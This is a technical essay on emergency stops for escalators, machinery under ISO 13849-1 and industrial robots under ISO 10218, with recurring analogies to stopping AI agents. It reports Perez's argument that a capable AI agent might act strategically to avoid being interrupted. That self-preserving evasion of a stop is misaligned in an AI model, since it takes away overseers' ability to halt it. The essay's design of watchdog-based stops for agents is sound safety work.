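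The announcements may not explain the difference between 23 minutes and two, because the two Davis cases differ in other ways. In July someone was directly ahead of the woman, and the February death had been in the news for weeks. People also pressed such buttons before the campaign. When an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station ran backwards in September 2021 and hurt nine people, a passenger found the button and pressed it, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. One injured rider told NECN that the injuries would otherwise have been much worse. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these four cases, because news outlets rarely report an escalator that someone stopped before it hurt anyone.

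Training does not guarantee that people will act, either. Airline pilots have the training and authority to abandon a landing, and an explicit rule tells them to do so if the approach is unstable, for instance if the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that found they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Going around again takes time and fuel and has its own risks, so pilots have more to weigh than someone at a stop button.

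### Needless stops

Pranksters will sometimes press a stop button that anyone can use. On an escalator this can injure riders, who may fall because an emergency stop takes effect at once. Perez describes a gentler "glide stop" that the Washington transit authority used for routine halts, which brought its escalators to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

A glide stop is unsuitable when someone's scarf is caught in the steps. If an escalator moving at 0.5 m/s slows evenly over 1.5 metres, it takes 6 seconds to stop and pulls in another 1.5 metres of cloth. If it stops in 0.3 metres instead, it takes 1.2 seconds and pulls in a fifth as much, but the deceleration is five times as great, so other riders are more likely to lose their balance. The escalator therefore only partly meets clause 4.1.1.6. A person who sees someone caught in the steps should press the button without hesitation,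 but a needless press can make riders fall.

The Washington authority at first left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because officials feared that pranksters would cause falls. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Keeping the buttons obscure may have prevented some pranks, but it also made them useless to most people who might need them.

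London relies on punishing misuse after the event. Its railway byelaws make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which leaves room for honest mistakes. The threat does not deter everyone. Perez reports that one railway operator counted 219 deliberate misuses of its alarms in a single year, though we cannot judge how serious that is without knowing the number of genuine uses.

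Letting everyone present stop a machine also makes it hard to find out who pressed the button. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, a 1997 case about a shop escalator, a Maryland court declined to presume that the operator had been negligent. Perez uses the case to show that such open access may make it impossible to trace responsibility to anyone afterwards. A factory can reduce this problem by automatically recording which button was pressed and when. The record would also help with the inspection before the reset.

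### Who is responsible when nobody presses

Under clause 4.1.1.3, an emergency stop may not replace safeguards. One reason is that people can react too slowly to prevent an accident. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a worker half a metre away, so it will hit the worker in 0.5 seconds. If a colleague takes one second to notice, decide and press the button, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, it stops 0.8 seconds too late. A colleague who reacted twice as fast would still be too late. Only a safeguard that needs no human decision could have prevented the impact, though the button may still limit how long the arm presses the worker against a wall.

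ISO 13850 is a design standard and does not determine legal liability, but it affects which questions are worth asking after an accident. If the robot had no fence or light curtain because the designer expected someone to press the button in time, the design violated clause 4.1.1.3 regardless of what the colleague did. Blaming the colleague for being slow would treat a person as a safeguard, which the standard does not allow. The investigators should also ask whether the button was within reach, whether people could see which machine it stopped, and whether the employer had discouraged people from using it.

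People tend to first blame the person who was standing there. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison a human operator protects an automated system by taking the blame for its failure. Perez cites the idea and argues that rules requiring human oversight push liability onto frontline workers who have little control. He also notes that people become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs intervention. An emergency stop button can make workers more likely to be blamed, because its presence suggests that the nearest worker was in control. In the robot example the worker had a button but no real chance to prevent the injury.

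That argument does not excuse everyone. In the packaging example, a trained operator who saw the sleeve catch, had ten seconds to act and walked away would bear some responsibility. The designer would also be responsible for leaving the roller without a guard.

The Davis riders are a less typical case. Elish's operators often could not have prevented the failure, but the riders could have stopped the escalator, because the button was close by and McCluskey was in danger for many minutes. However, they had no training and had not agreed to supervise the station. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) quotes social media users who wanted the riders held liable. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant, blamed the MBTA, which he said had breached its duty to passengers. McCluskey's sister asked where the station staff had been. According to Infobae, the inspector on duty had started at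 4:45 and was doing the checks for opening the station.

The ranking in ISO 13850 supports the sister's question. For 23 minutes only a person's decision could have stopped the escalator, and for most of that time the only people there were passengers. An inquiry would have to consider whether the escalator could have detected the trapped clothing, and whether someone should have been watching the cameras or standing on the platform. The announcements about the red button cost little and may well save lives, but they improve only the use of the button, which the standard treats as a backup.

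## How reliable a stop must be: an emergency stop circuit under ISO 13849-1

An emergency stop can go unused for months, during which a contact can weld shut or a wire can chafe through unnoticed. ISO 13849-1 gives designers a method for estimating how often a safety function will fail dangerously and deciding what rate is acceptable.

### From the button to the motor

ISO notes that emergency stop equipment typically has input, processing and output elements. On the packaging line's conveyor, the input element is the red button, the processing element is a safety relay (a small unit that checks the button's signals), and the output element is a pair of contactors. A contactor is a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. The motor's supply runs through one contactor and then the other, so either can cut it off. Pressing the button causes a category 0 stop. Two contacts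 inside the button open, the safety relay switches off both electromagnets, and the springs pull the contactors open.

While the conveyor runs, current flows through the button's contacts, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire also interrupts it, so the conveyor stops and someone comes to look. If the button sent a signal only when pressed, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone needed the stop. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of the German accident insurers, lists this "principle of de-energization" among the basic safety principles. Cutting the power does not by itself make a vertical axis safe, so the brake that holds the load also becomes part of the safety function.

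A short circuit has the opposite effect. If two damaged wires touch, current can flow around an open contact as if nobody had pressed the button. This is one reason for having two contacts, since the relay still stops the conveyor if only one of them appears to open, and then prevents it from restarting. The designer may also rule out a short circuit between two wires if, for example, they run in separate cables.

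Contacts can weld together when a large current passes through them, and a spring may be too weak to pull them apart. Emergency stop buttons therefore have direct-opening contacts, in which rigid parts transmit the force of the hand to break the weld. But if the contact block has come loose from the back of the button, pressing the button no longer opens the contacts. Eaton's *What's the difference between emergency stop and emergency switching off?* describes a self-monitoring contact that triggers the stop if the block comes off.

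If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power. The relay detects the welded contactor through an auxiliary contact mechanically linked to the main ones, and blocks a restart until someone replaces the contactor.

### The five performance levels

A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working. A broken wire that stops the conveyor unnecessarily is a safe failure. ISO grades safety functions by their hourly rate of dangerous failure, from performance level (PL) a to e. The third column below converts these rates into years.

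| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

The boundary between PL c and PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a circuit at this boundary has just under a 0.9 per cent chance of failing dangerously in a year. A factory with 1,000 such circuits would have about nine dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because someone would find the fault before an emergency occurred.

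The last column refers to IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machine control systems. According to ZVEI, the association of the German electrical industry, IEC 62061 expresses its target as a safety integrity level (SIL), while ISO 13849-1 uses a performance level (PL). A designer may use either standard. The two scales measure the same thing, but SIL 1 covers both PL b and PL c.

### Which level an emergency stop needs

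The designer finds the required level by assessing how severe the injury could be, how much people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A slight injury, meaning one that is normally reversible, starts at PL a, and a serious one starts at PL c. Frequent or long exposure raises the requirement by one level, and so does a hazard that people can hardly avoid.

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there. For avoidability, the 2023 edition of the standard lists five factors. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German accident insurers, three of them can each determine avoidability alone: how fast the danger develops, whether people can perceive it, and whether they have room to get away. The operator's skill and the machine's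 complexity count only in combination with other factors.

Hauke and colleagues apply the method to a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator places the paper by hand in every cycle, the knife can amputate fingers, and it drops too fast to dodge. All three answers are unfavourable, so the safety functions need PL e. On the conveyor, a roller can crush an arm, and a person with a caught sleeve can hardly pull free. But if a worker reaches in only once an hour, for a minute, to clear a jam, the result is PL d.

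The designer may lower the requirement by one level if a hazardous event is unlikely, but has to justify the decision in writing. A good accident record for existing machines is not enough to justify a lower level than theirs. For example, if guillotines with PL e protection rarely injure anyone, that may be because of the protection.

Hauke and colleagues point out that an emergency stop, as a complementary protective measure, does not by definition require a particular performance level. They conclude that ISO 13849 still applies to it, because people need the emergency stop most when a guard has failed or someone has bypassed it. Engineers usually quote a minimum of PL c or SIL 1 from clause 4.1.5 of ISO 13850. PL c is stricter, since a PL c circuit may fail fewer than three times per million hours and a SIL 1 circuit up to ten. The risk assessment or a type-C standard, such as the one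 for robots, can require more than this minimum.

Reaching a higher level can take little extra work. The guillotine's control system already has stop functions at PL e, and the emergency stop uses them. The designer only has to add a button with a two-channel circuit for the emergency stop to reach PL e as well.

### The life of the components

Mechanical parts wear out with use, so manufacturers state their life as a number of operations. The B10d value is the number of operations after which 10 per cent of the components have failed dangerously. If a manufacturer gives only the value for failures of all kinds, the designer may assume that half of the failures are dangerous and double that value to get B10d.

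Suppose the conveyor's button has a B10d of 100,000 operations, and someone presses it once a week to test it. At 52 operations a year, it would take about 1,900 years for 10 per cent of such buttons to fail. If buttons fail at a constant rate, the mean time to dangerous failure is about ten times as long:

100,000 / (0.1 × 52) ≈ 19,200 years

The figure means that about one in 19,200 buttons in normal service will fail dangerously each year. No button will last 19,200 years, and the figure holds only for the period the standard assumes the equipment will be in use, normally 20 years.

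The other parts of the circuit are less impressive. As invented figures, take a relay with a mean time to dangerous failure of 400 years and a contactor with a B10d of one million operations. The conveyor starts and stops 20 times an hour for 4,000 hours a year, which makes 80,000 operations, and the contactor's mean time to dangerous failure is 1,000,000 / (0.1 × 80,000) = 125 years. For parts in a chain, the failure rates add up:

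1/19,200 + 1/400 + 1/125 ≈ 1/95

One channel, with the button, the relay and a single contactor, therefore has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 95 years, or 1.2 dangerous failures per million hours, which corresponds to PL c. The contactor causes three quarters of these failures and the button about half a per cent, so a more expensive button would be a waste of money. The contactor reaches its B10d value after 12.5 years, and the factory has to replace it by then for the calculation to stay valid.

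A long chain can reach a lower performance level than any of its parts does alone. In one of Hauke and colleagues' examples, a single button has to stop three drives, so the designer adds the failure rates of the button, the logic and all three drives. If each of these five blocks fails 0.3 times per million hours, each reaches PL d on its own, but together they fail 1.5 times per million hours and reach only PL c.

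### Why good components are not enough

The button alone fails about six times per billion hours, which is better than PL e requires. ISO does not let the designer use that figure for a whole channel. Except in architecture category 4, the designer must cap each channel's mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years. A single channel at this cap fails 1.14 times per million hours, which is PL c, so better parts alone cannot raise it above PL c. Hauke and colleagues explain that the cap keeps component reliability from outweighing the circuit's structure and self-tests. This seems wise, since a figure like the button's 19,200 years is extrapolated far beyond what a manufacturer could observe.

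The architecture categories classify how the circuit is built and are independent of the stop categories. The conveyor makes a category 0 stop whichever architecture category its circuit belongs to.

| Architecture category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest possible PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | The stop can fail | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | The stop can fail, but this is less likely | c |
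| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | The stop can fail until the next test finds the fault | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels | The stop still works, but some faults stay hidden | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels with thorough monitoring | The stop still works, even if undetected faults accumulate | e |

A component is well tried if it has a long record in similar applications or if its makers built and verified it using principles that show it is suitable. Direct-opening switches qualify, but complex components such as microprocessors and programmable controllers do not. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition made this exclusion binding.

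Testing matters more than the quality of the parts when a stop circuit has two channels. Suppose the conveyor has two independent channels, each with a mean time to dangerous failure of 95 years. If nobody tests them, each has a 19 per cent chance of failing within 20 years, and the chance that both fail is 3.6 per cent. If somebody tests both channels once a year and repairs any fault, the stop fails only if both channels fail in the same year, and the chance of that happening within 20 years is about 0.2 per cent. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.02 per cent.

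ISO measures this effect as diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. For some kinds of monitoring that work only when a signal changes, a designer may claim 99 per cent coverage if the signal changes at least once a month, and none if it changes less than once a year. The conveyor's contactors open at every ordinary stop, so the relay can check them 20 times an hour, but the button's contacts move only when someone presses it. If people press the button only in emergencies, the designer may be unable to claim any coverage for it, which is a good reason for the weekly press.

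Hauke and colleagues prefer automatic tests because operators often skip manual ones out of idleness, pressure of work or poor organisation. The relay could prompt operators to press the button each week and block the next start until someone has pressed it.

Two channels also help little if the same event disables both. An overvoltage could destroy both halves of the relay, or dust could jam both contactors. If 2 per cent of channel failures have such a common cause, the conveyor has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing both channels to a single event within 20 years. That is about twenty times the risk of two independent failures with monthly testing. If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, which is not much better than for two channels that nobody tests. Hauke and colleagues also consider the benefit of redundancy almost gone at 10 per cent.

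For architecture categories 2, 3 and 4, ISO 13849-1 therefore requires at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of eight countermeasures. Physically separating the channels' signal paths earns 15 points, using different technologies or designs earns 20, and protecting against contamination and electromagnetic interference earns 25. A partly implemented measure earns no points. The score is a crude substitute for a failure rate that nobody can measure. A designer can pass without using different technologies.

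### What the calculation assumes

The calculation requires known failure rates for the components. Manufacturers' data are best, but the standard gives conservative typical values for parts without any. The calculation also assumes that the rates are constant. Many components fail more often when new and when worn out, so the method ignores early failures and relies on the factory to replace worn parts in time. A draft technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, tells users of these models to check that the assumption fits their system.

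The calculation mainly covers random faults. If an electrician wires the second contactor in the wrong place, every press of the button will fail in the same way until someone corrects the wiring. Hauke and colleagues call this a systematic failure and warn that even the best failure rates are worthless if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. In their example, a single surge in the power supply disables two standard programmable controllers, one in each channel.

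Software errors are also systematic, because a program does not wear out and any error in it was there from the start. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires a written specification, reviews, tests and control over later changes for safety software, rather than giving it a failure rate. The measures are stricter for higher performance levels. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

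The method also assumes that nobody is trying to make the stop fail. DGUV notes that the standard does not cover IT security, although it acknowledges that security can affect safety functions. The assumption failed in 2017, when attackers used malware, later named Triton, against the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. Some of them went into their safe state and shut down the process, and the owner investigated. The security company FireEye described the attack publicly that December, and in 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute for its connection with the malware.

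Plants of this kind generally follow standards other than ISO 13849-1, which applies only to safety functions triggered more than once a year, but an attack invalidates the arithmetic in the same way. An attacker chooses the moment and can use the same method on both channels, so multiplying two small probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail. The assumption behind the failure rates did not hold, but the fail-safe design still stopped the process without anyone having to recognise an attack.

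Perez argues that a sufficiently capable AI agent can act strategically to avoid being interrupted. A conveyor never does this, so machine builders had no reason to include it in their reliability figures. A designer who used those figures for an agent's stop would leave out this cause of failure.

### A comparable claim for a software stop

A command to stop an AI agent has no published B10d value, but one alternative is to test it many times and count the failures. If the command fails once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance that it works 3,000 times in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees 3,000 successes in a row can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

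This claim is weaker than the one for the conveyor. If a circuit fails once per million hours and a weekly test finds any fault, a fault goes unnoticed for half a week on average, or 84 hours. The chance that the stop is out of order when someone needs it is therefore 84 in a million, or about 0.008 per cent. A tester would need about 36,000 trials without a failure to support the same figure for a software stop.

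The main difficulty is making the trials represent the conditions in which people will use the stop. Running enough trials is easier. If each takes a minute, one computer can run 3,000 in 50 hours, and several computers can share the work. But stopping an idle agent 3,000 times mostly shows that the same program gives the same result. A useful trial would interrupt the agent at a random point in a realistic task, sometimes with a slow network or an overloaded computer, and then check in the storage service that no more files disappear.

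Suppose 2 per cent of real emergencies occur while the host program is waiting for a large deletion job to finish, and the stop never works then. If the tests didn't cover that case, the testers could record 3,000 successes even though the true failure rate is 2 per cent, twenty times the rate they claim.

The result also no longer holds once the system changes. A new model, a new tool or an update to the host program may introduce an error that the earlier trials could not have found. A company that updates its agent every week would have to repeat the trials every week, or show that each update cannot affect the stop. The trials are even weaker evidence that the stop will work against an attacker. A stop that fails in one situation in a million will seem very reliable in testing, but an attacker who can create that situation can make it fail every time.

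The designer can make the claim easier to support by building a stop that does not depend on the model or the host program. Hauke and colleagues recommend an external watchdog for safety software. This is a separate device that monitors a regular signal from the program and puts the machine into a safe state if the program does not run correctly. For an agent, a separate service could issue credentials that last for one minute and renew them only if nobody has pressed stop. A lost connection would end the agent's access within a minute, much as a broken wire stops the conveyor. The service would be small and rarely change, so its test results would stay valid for longer than the agent's.

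A second channel, such as a command that shuts down the host program, would help if the credential service failed. But the two channels would need separate computers and separate logins. If they shared an administrator account, a lost password could disable both.

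## Industrial robots under ISO 10218: emergency, protective and normal stops

Under the general standards, the designer chooses a stop category and a performance level for each machine. ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots, specifies many of these choices for reprogrammable arms with three or more axes. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so designers can assume that users are trained adults, which they can't do for the stop button on an escalator.

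ISO replaced the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot alone and is mainly for its manufacturer. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is mainly for the integrator, who combines the robot with tools, safeguards and other machines.

Suppose a robot arm welds brackets inside a fence with one gate. A programmer can control the arm from inside the fence with a teach pendant, a hand-held unit with a screen, motion keys and its own emergency stop button. The table shows the stops that might occur in one day.

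| Moment | Stop | What starts it | Stop category | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a clamp during automatic running | Emergency stop | Someone presses a red button | 0 or 1 | Someone releases the button, then gives a start command |
| A worker opens the gate | Protective stop | The switch on the gate | 0 or 1, or 2 with a monitored standstill | The worker leaves and closes the gate, then someone resets the interlock and starts the robot |
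| The programmer inside lets go of the pendant | Protective stop | The enabling device in the programmer's hand | 0, or 1 with monitored braking | The programmer grips the device again and presses a motion key |
| The shift ends | Normal stop | The operator | Any, depending on the risk assessment | The operator gives an ordinary start command |

The categories for the two protective stops come from DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. Current products offer similar choices. For example, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a page from the company's manual, lists safe torque off or safe stop 1 for the emergency stop, and either of those or safe stop 2 for the protective stop.

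### Automatic running

In automatic mode, the gate must be closed and the other safeguards must be working. If the arm hits a clamp, anyone at an operating position can press an emergency stop button.

In a category 0 stop, the mechanical brakes clamp the joints while the arm is still moving. This can stop the arm quickly, but DGUV warns that it wears the brakes and so makes the robot less safe over time. A category 1 stop spares the brakes but depends on drive electronics that are not normally designed for safety functions. DGUV accepts this if a safe timer cuts the power afterwards, because the robot uses the same electronics all day and a fault would usually disrupt production before anyone needed the emergency stop. DGUV considers it unlikely but possible that the electronics would fail at the moment someone presses the button.

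The standards also do not specify whether the arm brakes along its programmed path or as hard as its motors allow. Staying on the path makes the welding torch less likely to strike the workpiece, but braking as hard as possible can stop the arm sooner.

### A worker opens the gate

Workers may open the gate many times a shift, for example to clean the torch, so the robot has a separate input for protective stops. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, whereas a protective stop must end those that the safeguard is meant to control. Opening the gate must therefore stop the arm and the welding arc, but a conveyor outside the fence can keep running.

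The arm must stop before the worker can reach it. DGUV assumes the worker walks at 1.6 m/s. If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the worker covers about 1.3 metres, so the gate has to be at least that far from the nearest point the arm can reach. If the factory lacks the space, the integrator can fit a lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

One type of lock opens when the power fails, which could let someone reach a part that is still slowing to a stop. The other type stays locked, which delays a rescuer until somebody uses the emergency release. DGUV does not generally prefer either type, but it requires an escape release inside the cell if people could become trapped there.

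Category 2 is useful here because the arm keeps its exact position, provided that a safety function monitors the standstill.

Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because a worker may still be inside. The 2025 edition has clauses on restart interlocks, which block a restart until someone resets them. The reset control should be outside the fence, where the person using it can see the whole cell.

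### A programmer inside the fence

Someone programming a weld often has to stand close to the torch while the arm moves, so the gate cannot protect them. The programmer turns a lockable switch to manual mode, which limits the speed at the robot's tool holder to 250 mm/s. DGUV considers being bumped by the robot the main danger at this speed, and recommends a lower speed if the arm could crush someone against a fixture.

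The arm moves only while the programmer holds an enabling device, usually a switch on the pendant, and also presses a motion key. The enabling device has three positions:

- Released, it stops the robot.
- Pressed to the middle position, it permits movement but does not start any.
- Squeezed beyond the middle position, it stops the robot again.

The squeezed position exists because frightened people may clench their hands instead of opening them. With a two-position device, the robot would keep moving if a programmer whose arm was caught in the fixture clenched the device. DGUV says robots built since February 2007 must have the three-position type, although the older type is less tiring to hold. When the programmer relaxes a clenched hand, the device passes through the middle position again, but this must not re-enable movement. The programmer has to let go completely before enabling movement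 again.

The motion key does not have to meet the same reliability requirements as the enabling device. If the key sticks, the arm may move as soon as the programmer grips the enabling device. DGUV recommends mentioning this in training.

Some programs also need a test at full speed with a person inside the fence. The programmer has to select high speed separately and stand in a protected place, with at least half a metre between the arm's calculated stopping point and the fence. After more than five minutes with nobody gripping the enabling device, high speed switches off and the programmer has to select it again.

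The 2011 edition let designers leave the 250 mm/s limit unmonitored and rely on the enabling device alone, if the risk assessment supported this. If a fault makes the arm move at 2 m/s and the programmer takes 0.3 seconds to let go of the device, the arm travels 60 centimetres before it begins to brake, compared with 7.5 centimetres at the permitted speed. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of the new edition, says that most robots will need safe monitoring of this limit.

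### Letting go and pressing a button

Someone has to decide to press an emergency stop button. An enabling device also stops the robot without a decision, when its holder faints, trips or drops the pendant. This works because the robot needs a person's continuous permission to move.

This only protects the person holding the device. If the programmer does not notice a colleague standing behind the arm, the programmer will keep holding the switch and the arm will keep moving. DGUV therefore recommends extra protection for anyone else who has to be inside, such as an enabling device of their own. If the two devices are connected so that the arm moves only while both are in the middle position, either person can stop it by letting go.

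Holding an enabling device is also tiring, and a slipping thumb causes needless stops. Nobody could hold one for a whole shift, so ISO 10218 relies on the fence in automatic mode and requires the device only when someone works inside the fence without its protection.

The same arrangement could work for an AI agent. A user watching an agent delete files could hold down a key, and the host program would stop carrying out deletions when the user let go. The speed limit would matter here too, because a user who takes two seconds to react would lose 40 files if the agent deleted 20 a second, but only one if it deleted one every two seconds. An overnight job needs something closer to a fence, such as giving the agent access only to a copy of the folder.

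### One source of movement commands

The enabling device permits the robot to move but does not control where the command to move comes from. If the factory's central computer sends a start command while the programmer is gripping the device and bending over the fixture, then without another safeguard the robot could carry out the command, because the grip permits movement.

Under a rule called single point of control, no other source can start a robot's motion while someone controls it locally. Part 1 of ISO 10218 lists this among the safety functions, and Part 2 has clauses on how it works with local and remote control of a whole cell.

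Under this rule, only one person can make the robot move, but anyone at a button can stop it. For example, someone outside the fence can halt the arm while the programmer is using it.

AI agents also need this rule, because a host program may accept instructions from a user, a schedule and other software. If a technician has paused an agent to restore deleted files, a scheduled job should not be able to restart it. The technician could prevent this by withholding the agent's credentials from every source until the repair is finished, while leaving the stop available to everyone.

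Unplugging a robot's teach pendant breaks the emergency stop circuit and stops the whole installation. A factory that shares one pendant among several robots may need to move it while production continues, so the integrator adds a temporary bypass. DGUV notes that the relevant standards do not specify how to build this bypass, and warns that workers may jam the bypass button for convenience. It recommends limiting the bypass to a few minutes, after which the installation stops unless someone has reconnected a pendant or fitted a special plug.

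### The end of the shift

An operator uses a normal stop to stop the robot when nothing is wrong, such as at the end of a shift. European law already required a control for this, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a normal stop as a safety function. According to IBF Solutions, the normal stop should stop the robot safely, for example without dropping its load, and is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

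Operators are tempted to use the emergency stop for routine stops because the red button is easy to find and always works. In a factory with three shifts a day and 250 working days a year, using it to end every shift would cause 750 unnecessary emergency stops a year. If these were category 0 stops from full speed, they would wear the brakes. Operators who found the button pressed every morning would also get used to releasing it without checking for danger. The factory can test the button with the arm at rest, so it does not need daily emergency stops as a test.

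People may misuse an agent's stop in the same way. If the only way to pause an agent is to kill its host program mid-task, some users will do that routinely and leave work half-finished, while others will put off stopping it. A separate pause control that lets the agent finish its current file would let users reserve the emergency stop for emergencies.

### Published stopping times and distances

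To position the gate, the integrator needs to know how far the arm travels after a stop command. ISO 10218-1 therefore requires the maker to publish stopping times and distances for the three axes with the greatest reach or travel. The stopping time includes a nearly constant delay before braking starts and the braking time, which depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is extended.

For a category 0 stop, the 2011 edition required stopping figures at maximum load, speed and extension. If the robot also had a category 1 stop, the maker had to give stopping distances at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of each maximum. A category 0 stop is harder to predict because it relies on the mechanical brakes, whose performance varies with temperature, wear and dirt.

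In DGUV's example figures for a jointed arm at maximum load and speed, the main axes turned between 17 and 63 degrees after the stop command, depending on the axis, the extension and the stop category. If a joint turns another 30 degrees, a tool 2 metres from it moves more than a metre. If the integrator uses a position switch to keep the arm away from the fence, the switch has to trigger early enough to allow for this movement.

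The published figures are only a guide, so the integrator has to check them on the finished installation, and the maker has to explain how to measure them. Some robots can record their own stops, and DGUV also lists a light barrier and a measuring tape as a suitable method. The 2025 edition has a mandatory annex on measurement, and its safety functions include limits on stopping time and distance. A controller could enforce such a limit by slowing the arm whenever its load or position would make it take too long to stop.

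A supplier of AI agents could publish comparable data, such as the number of deletions that still go through after a stop command, measured with many jobs waiting and a slow network. Customers would have to repeat the test on their own storage service, because a supplier cannot know how many requests that service accepts in advance.

### What changed in 2025

The biggest change is that the standard now states explicitly much that careful readers previously had to infer. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than twenty, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the working group and works for a robot manufacturer, expects every manufacturer, including the large ones, to have gaps to fill.

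The reliability requirements now differ between functions. The 2011 edition generally required performance level (PL) d with architecture category 3 for every safety function, unless a comprehensive risk assessment justified something else. IBF Solutions reports that the new Part 2 sets a default level for each function: PL d for the protective stop, the enabling function and the reduced speed, and PL c, whose failure limit is three times as high, for the emergency stop.

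The emergency stop now has the lowest default of the four, which fits its role as a backup. Workers rely on the protective stop whenever they open the gate, so if it fails, the next person to walk in may find the arm still moving. People rarely need the emergency stop, and its failure normally leads to an accident only if something else has failed too. The default is only a minimum. Doosan Robotics, for example, reports 0.03 dangerous failures per million hours for its emergency stop (PL e) and 0.46 for its protective stop (PL d).

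A designer can still depart from the defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the list of functions in Part 2 informative (not binding), but IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) includes "normative" (binding) in the title of the same annex. Part 1's annex on safety functions is normative.

The draft that KEBA discusses also relaxed the requirement for architecture category 3. A designer using the parallel standard IEC 62061 could omit the redundant circuit if the function had fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. KEBA's specialists wonder whether this will lead to single-channel safety circuits in robots. Doosan's protective stop, at 0.463, slightly exceeds this limit but still qualifies because it has a category 3 architecture.

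The new edition also divides robots into two classes by the arm's total mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Class I is for weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and their safety functions usually need only PL b. The manufacturer must measure the force with a prescribed test. Class II covers all other robots, including nearly any welding robot. According to The Robot Report, both classes still need hardwired emergency stop buttons.

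The cybersecurity requirements are also new, and ISO limits them to what affects the robot's safety. On a modern robot, the 250 mm/s limit and the boundaries of the arm's movement are settings in the controller. An attacker who changed them could make the robot dangerous even if every switch and brake still worked.

On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, so robots that meet them are presumed to conform to it. Listing under the Regulation that replaces the Directive in January 2027 is separate. The United States has adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adds a third part on the use of robot cells.

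### The maker's duties and the integrator's

The maker sells an incomplete machine, an arm without a tool or a fence to protect people who walk up to it. The maker cannot know whether the arm will weld brackets or stack boxes. Part 1 requires the maker to provide stopping functions, inputs for external gates and buttons, the means of controlling the robot safely, and stopping data.

The integrator decides where the fence goes, which devices trigger a protective stop and what else has to stop with the robot. Suppose the welding cell also has a turntable that presents the brackets and a second arm that removes finished parts. Opening the gate must then also stop the turntable if it can crush a hand, and the second arm if it can reach the same spot. Part 2 has separate clauses on the emergency stop's span of control and on stopping associated equipment.

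DGUV allows the integrator to limit each emergency stop button to one section of a very large installation if people can recognise the sections from the layout, signs mark the buttons, and the staff have had training.

A robot cell can be dangerous even when each machine in it works as its maker intended, because combining the machines can create new hazards. ISO 10218 makes the integrator responsible for dealing with these hazards and for informing the user about the finished cell. Nelson Shea points out that a factory that buys an arm and builds the cell itself may think these duties under Part 2 do not apply to it, but they apply to whoever does the integration.

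AI agents have a similar division of work. A supplier can provide a model and a host program with a stop command, but whoever connects them to a mailbox, a payment service and a second agent decides what has to stop together. Someone who does this at home is the integrator, probably without stopping data or a list of what the stop leaves running.

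## Robots that share space with people: stopping without switching off

A fence and a gate switch suit a robot that people approach a few times a shift. Suppose an arm takes brackets from a tray and hands them to a worker at an assembly table. The worker comes within its reach every few minutes, so a fence would be in the way, and an emergency stop at each handover would waste much of the shift. The designer needs protection that pauses the arm only briefly or just slows it down.

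### Why only the application is collaborative

Manufacturers sell light arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots", or cobots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 does not use the term. According to ISO, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, and the application includes the workpieces and the program as well as the robot. The same arm might safely hand a worker a foam block but cut them with a sheet-metal bracket, or trap their hand after somebody moves the table closer. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) warns that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may not adequately control the remaining dangers.

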